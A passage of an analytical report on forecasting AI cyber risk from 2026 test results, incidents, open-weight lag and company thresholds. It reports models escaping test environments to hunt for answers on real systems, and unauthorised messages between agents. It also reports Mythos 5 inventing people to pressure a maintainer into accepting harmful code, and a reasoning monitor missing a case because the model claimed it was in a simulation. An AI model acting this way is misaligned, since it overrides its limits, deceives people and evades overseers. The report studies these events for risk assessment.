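Few researchers have tried to combine separate warning signs into one measure and check it against a more complete task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for behaviours instead of stages of self-replication in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives (goals that differ from what people intended), harmful capabilities and the ability to avoid monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so the combined score is low if any one of them is low. They then ran the models through 400 simulated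 cases, counting a failure when a model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it.

Total scores and failure rates had a correlation of 0.84 across the models. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Some of the agreement probably arose because the researchers built each scenario from behaviours that the score already included.

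GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, a difference that a forecast based on capability alone would have missed. The correlation can't be used to predict when a future model will reach a given failure rate, because it only ranks existing models. To use the same approach for self-replication, testers would need to run the complete task in a closed environment and check whether scores on its parts predict the outcome.

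### The incidents of 2026

In the incidents of summer 2026, models under test reached real systems. Nobody had set these incidents as tasks, graded their difficulty or counted earlier failures, so they were not part of a series of tasks ordered by difficulty.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had got out of a closed environment during a hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (models working through many steps with tools) had gained unintended internet access as early as 26 May, during training. They broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July, and a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

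An internal team had already noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled a related security problem didn't know its significance. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, where the models could reach the internet although they had been told they could not. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the access. In August, Anthropic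 found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

Other companies' models had also reached outside systems in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case.

AISI's incident differed because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

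| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and tests | May to July 2026 | 19 July | 21 July |
| Claude models, first three incidents | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude model, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | early August |

The date of the earliest publicly known incident therefore moved back twice. In late July it seemed to be that month, by 30 July it was April, and by September it was January. A forecaster who had measured the time from an earlier test result to the first incident would have had to revise the figure both times, and may have to revise it again. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records without finding another case as serious, but other developers may not have searched as widely.

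The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The finished model never completed AISI's range The Last Ones, and no model did until April. That first completion came about three months too late to serve as a warning that models could break into real systems.

### How much the test environments explain

The companies first explained the incidents as the result of faulty tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that the real website's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken into it. Irregular therefore saw nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour. Anthropic took a similar view in July, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people want).

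The explanation is right that opportunity mattered. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. Instructions also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that attempt with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

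But an open connection can't be the whole cause. In Irregular's test with the unlucky company name, the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, so the fault allowed the incident but didn't make it likely. Weak security at the target explains why an attack worked but not why the model chose that target. OpenAI's environment was also meant to be closed, and its models found a way out themselves.

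Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. It revised its view after rerunning the attempt from different points with stronger signs that the systems were real. In these reruns, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

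Models also behaved differently in the same faulty set-up. In Anthropic's simulated version of a puzzle that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The rates should have been similar if the environment explained everything. This evidence is limited because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, and they might be more or less careful with real systems.

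AISI's results point the same way. Nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had been equally likely to act this way and the runs had been independent, the chance of GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for so few of the ten would have been only about 2%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused login details that another company's agent had left in public.

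Outside experts disagreed about what to emphasise. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She was more worried about the people who give such systems tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, pointed out that similar behaviour had appeared in models from several developers, all of which had strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both can be right. AISI had given its agents internet access without saying how they could use it, and some of its prompts wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

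### What the dates of such events can predict

The number of incidents discovered in a month depends on how many runs testers carry out, how many of those offer a way out of the test environment, how often models take it, and how often anyone notices. Suppose that testers carry out 50,000 runs a month, 2% offer a way out, models take it one time in 1,000, and testers notice half the cases. They would then discover one incident every two months on average. Doubling the number of runs would halve the expected wait for the first discovery, even if the models stayed the same.

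Changes in these factors can also cancel out. If models became four times as likely to use an escape route while testers closed three quarters of those routes, the number of incidents would stay the same. In late 2026, developers were training models to behave better, isolating tests more strictly and monitoring them more closely. Six months with few or no reported incidents could therefore mean safer models, safer tests or less effective detection.

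Better monitoring does not rule out the last possibility. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor it had developed, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the run as causing no real harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

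Incident rates are more useful than dates of first success, but only when they are measured under similar conditions. Anthropic's first review found incidents in about 1 run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. The rates differ nearly 2,000-fold, although some incidents in both sets involved Mythos 5. The tasks and the kinds of behaviour counted were different, which probably explains most of the gap. Neither rate would be a sensible estimate for a company using the same model with its normal safeguards.

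Some signs did come before the Hugging Face intrusion. The first unintended internet access happened about six weeks earlier, and the June alert came two weeks earlier. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. These are possible precursors, but OpenAI identified the trends after the incident, using monitors it had improved with knowledge of what happened. Like Howe's signal for copying, they would need testing on training runs that lead to no incident.

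It may be easier to predict which tests will lead to such events than when the events will happen. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. That is about a fifth of the total, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to try forbidden methods. The tests most likely to produce the next first success are therefore also among the most likely to produce an incident, because they give a model a goal it can't yet reach by permitted means and a large budget to keep trying.

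## What test success says about real attacks, open-weight models and company thresholds

The models that reached real systems in the summer of 2026 did so while trying to pass a test, but most of the harm governments worry about would come from people who deliberately use models to attack. Whether test success predicts real attacks therefore depends partly on what attackers do with an ability once a model has it.

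### What capability tests leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that testers were measuring ability and calling it risk. A full risk assessment identifies a possible harm and estimates how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A hacking test identifies the harm and measures whether a model could help cause it, but not how many attackers would use the model or what they would achieve.

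The paper lists four reasons why attackers adopt a new technology: it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires less skill, or gets past defences more easily. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

Their main example is phishing, fraudulent messages sent to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A forecaster who relied on tests would have expected a surge, because language models write such messages cheaply and well. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names.

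That drop suggests that the work of writing messages never held phishing back. If writing is a tenth of the work in a campaign, a model that does all the writing allows at most 11% more campaigns for the same effort. The tests may also have measured the wrong quality. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers deliberately make their messages easy to spot so that only the most gullible people reply.

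However, the absence of a phishing surge in 2023 doesn't prove that the warning was a false alarm, because nobody had said when the surge should arrive. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may adopt the technology slowly, in which case the surge would come later.

The argument about bottlenecks is also weaker for a model that carries out a whole attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own case study covered chat assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions, and they judged the risk to be moderate. When a model does only one part of the work, the rest still limits the attacker. A model that completes every stage of a cyber range removes more of those limits, so range results should be better evidence about real attacks than tests of a single skill.

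### From chatbots to agents in RAND's studies

The American research organisation RAND tested how much skill an attacker still needs. In its human trial, novices and more technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, had eight hours to try to solve CTF challenges with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

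The researchers later gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 through Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

A forecaster who had seen only the human trial would have expected novices to keep failing the harder challenges for some time. The trial showed no trend to extrapolate, because the success rate was close to zero and the benefit of AI was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, six months after the chatbots used in the trial.

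The models had improved in those six months, but RAND had also switched from chatbots that could only advise a person to agents that did the work themselves. RAND's comparison can't separate the two changes because it didn't run the August 2025 models as agents, and those models might have solved many of the challenges too. AISI had recorded the first success on an expert-level task in April 2025, when a model worked with its own tools. A forecaster who followed first successes would therefore have been less surprised by RAND's later result than one who followed the human trial.

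This gives limited support to first successes as a signal, because the challenges were passive systems with no defenders, and tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", which is a much narrower claim than saying they can break into a well-defended company.

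One of RAND's models also used progress that another model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from systems whose owners had only partly cleaned up after a break-in. But the second model's success in a test overstates what it could do from a fresh start.

### More flaws found, and more attacks

The first completion of The Last Ones in April 2026 coincided with a large rise in publicly recorded software flaws. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that the number of publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 of these organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It expected the count to keep rising, because flaws take time to enter the public record.

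The new model may not account for the whole increase. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and that much extra searching would probably have turned up more flaws with older models too. If spending on the search had tripled, for example, a count 3.6 times as high would mean only 20% more flaws per dollar.

Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false positives. Curl is heavily audited, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems.

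Epoch AI therefore separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. It considers Mythos Preview a major advance at building exploits, but is unsure how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. A model that can build exploits can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, so people have fewer mistaken reports to investigate.

The count also measures defenders' discoveries rather than attacks. Repairing a flaw removes an opportunity for attackers, but publishing the repair can show them where to look before users have installed it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested this under controlled conditions on a widely used web browser. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published repairs that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000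 each. Because the software was real, this is better evidence than success on a range that test success carries over to real attacks, but it doesn't show that criminals were doing the same.

By the autumn there were signs of actual attacks, notably the rise since September reported by the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency. In October a wave of critical flaws, which some called "Black October", became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. Lambert also warned against reading much into a large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange that month, because that industry has a long history of such thefts.

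A simple forecast would have correctly dated the rise. The first completion was in April, and adding AISI's open-weight lag of four to seven months gives August to November. The NCSC dated the rise from September.

The forecast may have been right for the wrong reason. It assumes that attackers were waiting for open models with the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in April, but older models might have been enough for attacks on familiar weaknesses. To find out, investigators would have to record which model the attackers used and test whether an earlier one could have carried out the same attacks.

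Constantin reported that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy test results in December by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. That advice makes sense even if the link between ranges and real attacks is uncertain, because replacing weak systems takes a long time and the same repairs also stop ordinary attacks.

### How far behind open models are

First successes most directly support forecasts of the open-weight lag, or how long it will take an open-weight model to complete the same task. The forecaster doesn't need to know how much harder the next task is or what attackers will do. There are also several past lags to learn from, but only one interval between The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

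AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model with about the same scores as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. Open models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI found that the gap had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months by mid-2026. The table includes AISI's results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and results for two later ones.

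| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | average steps on The Last Ones | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | average steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
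| Kimi K3 | average steps on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | first completion of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | just over 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking tests | best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The first four rows show a larger gap on the range than on short tasks. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many short tasks. If the difference is real, open models have caught up faster on individual skills than on long attacks. A defender who planned around the four-month figure for short tasks would then expect open models to carry out long attacks sooner than they actually could.

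The open-weight models cost less to run, though. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. If a model had a 2% chance of finishing on each attempt, it would have a 76% chance of finishing at least once in 71 attempts. But DeepSeek V4-Pro fell behind even Sonnet 4.5, so its chance may be practically zero, in which case the low price wouldn't help an attacker.

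AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests, and AISI notes that further training can often remove an open model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Why the lag did not predict the next step

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Every closed model in its comparison came out before those jumps. The estimated lag therefore shows how long open developers took to follow rapid but fairly regular progress. The methods behind a sudden improvement might be easier or harder to copy.

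On Epoch AI's index, a model on the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level only in November 2026. Suppose open models usually follow five months behind. If they could reproduce the jump as readily as earlier progress, they would match Mythos Preview in September 2026. If they only continued along the old trend, they would match it seven months later, in April 2027.

Kimi K3 was the first strong test, and its results in July were mixed. Measured by first success on The Last Ones, its lag was shorter than AISI's range. UK AISI and CAISI also ran it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of building an exploit, and the highest stage is being able to run any chosen code. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the highest stage, which the best closed models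 reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The range has a planted route and no defenders, so a model can finish it without being able to build the hardest kind of exploit. A forecaster who relied on the range would have concluded that open models had nearly matched the jump, while ExploitBench results suggested they were still considerably behind.

That gap did not last long for open models as a group. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's weights, the files needed to run it, for two weeks because of its hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64%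 to 100% of their simulated tests.

By this account, an open model followed Mythos Preview by four to five months, which is within AISI's range. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had chosen to restrict its own model, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They cite CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that doesn't show it matched Mythos Preview.

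GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the finding in *The Epoch Brief*, gives March or April, which may be just late enough to include Mythos Preview. The starting date therefore affects whether GLM-5.3 appears to have matched the jump.

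Irregular's tests of long attacks don't settle the question either. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a scenario that a model finishes once in many attempts counts fully towards the first but adds little to the second, which is an average over all runs.

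Measuring general ability is not a reliable substitute for measuring hacking ability. Since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is less than GLM-5.3's lag on hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged more in general ability than in hacking. Its general ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, six months before its release, and its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026, four months before.

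Later open models may be less capable at hacking than their developers could make them. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that in October Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If other developers do the same, the measured lag will grow even though their methods keep improving. A developer that chooses not to could then shorten the lag again with one release. The forecast would depend more on what a few companies choose to publish than on technical progress.

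### How OpenAI set its warning and its threshold

Companies also use test results to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that sets danger thresholds and treats advanced hacking as a key risk. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be difficult to set the thresholds and to judge whether a model has reached them.

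OpenAI has two of these thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so one success against one product would not be enough.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| February | deployed the first model it treated as High |
| 7 August | said it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
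| 1 September | designated Astra as its first Critical model |
| 3 September | released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The move from High to Critical took between six and seven months. The public warning came 25 days before the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days after the designation, so outsiders heard that such a model might exist less than four weeks before it went on sale with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

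The evidence behind the decision was closer to real attacks than a CTF is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks.

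These results answer much of the objection that tests use artificial targets. They do not show how attackers would use the model or how much damage the attacks would cause. A company's threshold is a judgement about the model's ability, and the company can reduce the risk by controlling who uses the model and for what, even if that ability stays the same.

OpenAI placed both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version made for approved defenders, at High. But GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. A forecaster who wants to predict misuse needs to know a model's restrictions as well as its level.

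After its August warning, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, before it was sure the warning was right. Acting when a company can no longer rule out a danger makes sense if missing it would be very harmful, but such a rule should also produce some false alarms. The public record for Critical contains one warning, which was confirmed. A warning system that was right only 5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing that record, so the record is very weak evidence of how far to trust the next warning.

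The designation also came three months before AISI published the Astra models' results on the Zero Energy range, so outsiders who waited for the first success there heard later than those who followed the company's announcements.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, and the company regularly tests its strongest models for advance warning that they are getting close. Each set of early-warning tests has an alert threshold, and a model should trigger an alert when it might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. An alert is therefore a forecast, and the period it covers depends on how often the company tests.

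Google DeepMind's method for judging hacking risk addresses part of what Lukošiūtė and Swanda found missing. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, researchers studied past high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could lower it. Under this method, a model's success on a test of one cheap step will matter little, even if the model makes that step free, while halving the cost of the most expensive step could matter a great deal.

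Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosure. This gives forecasters a warning date, but to calculate the lead time they would also need the date a later Gemini model reaches the critical level. Until one does, the alert could be an early warning or a false alarm.

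In April 2026 Google DeepMind added an earlier stage, called "tracked capability levels", according to an update to its post (Google DeepMind, 2025). When a model reaches one of these levels, the company must assess the risk and take proportionate precautions before the model reaches the critical level (Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). The extra stage should give more time to prepare. If companies publish the dates when their models reach each level, forecasters will also have more intervals to study.

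The faster AI progresses, the lower a company's alert threshold must be. Suppose a company tests every three months and considers a 40-hour time horizon critical. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 between tests, so the threshold must be 26 hours or lower. If they double every two months, as AISI's spring 2026 results roughly suggest, it must be 14 hours or lower. A company that had set it at 26 hours could test a model just below that level, get no alert, and find three months later that the next model had passed 70 hours.
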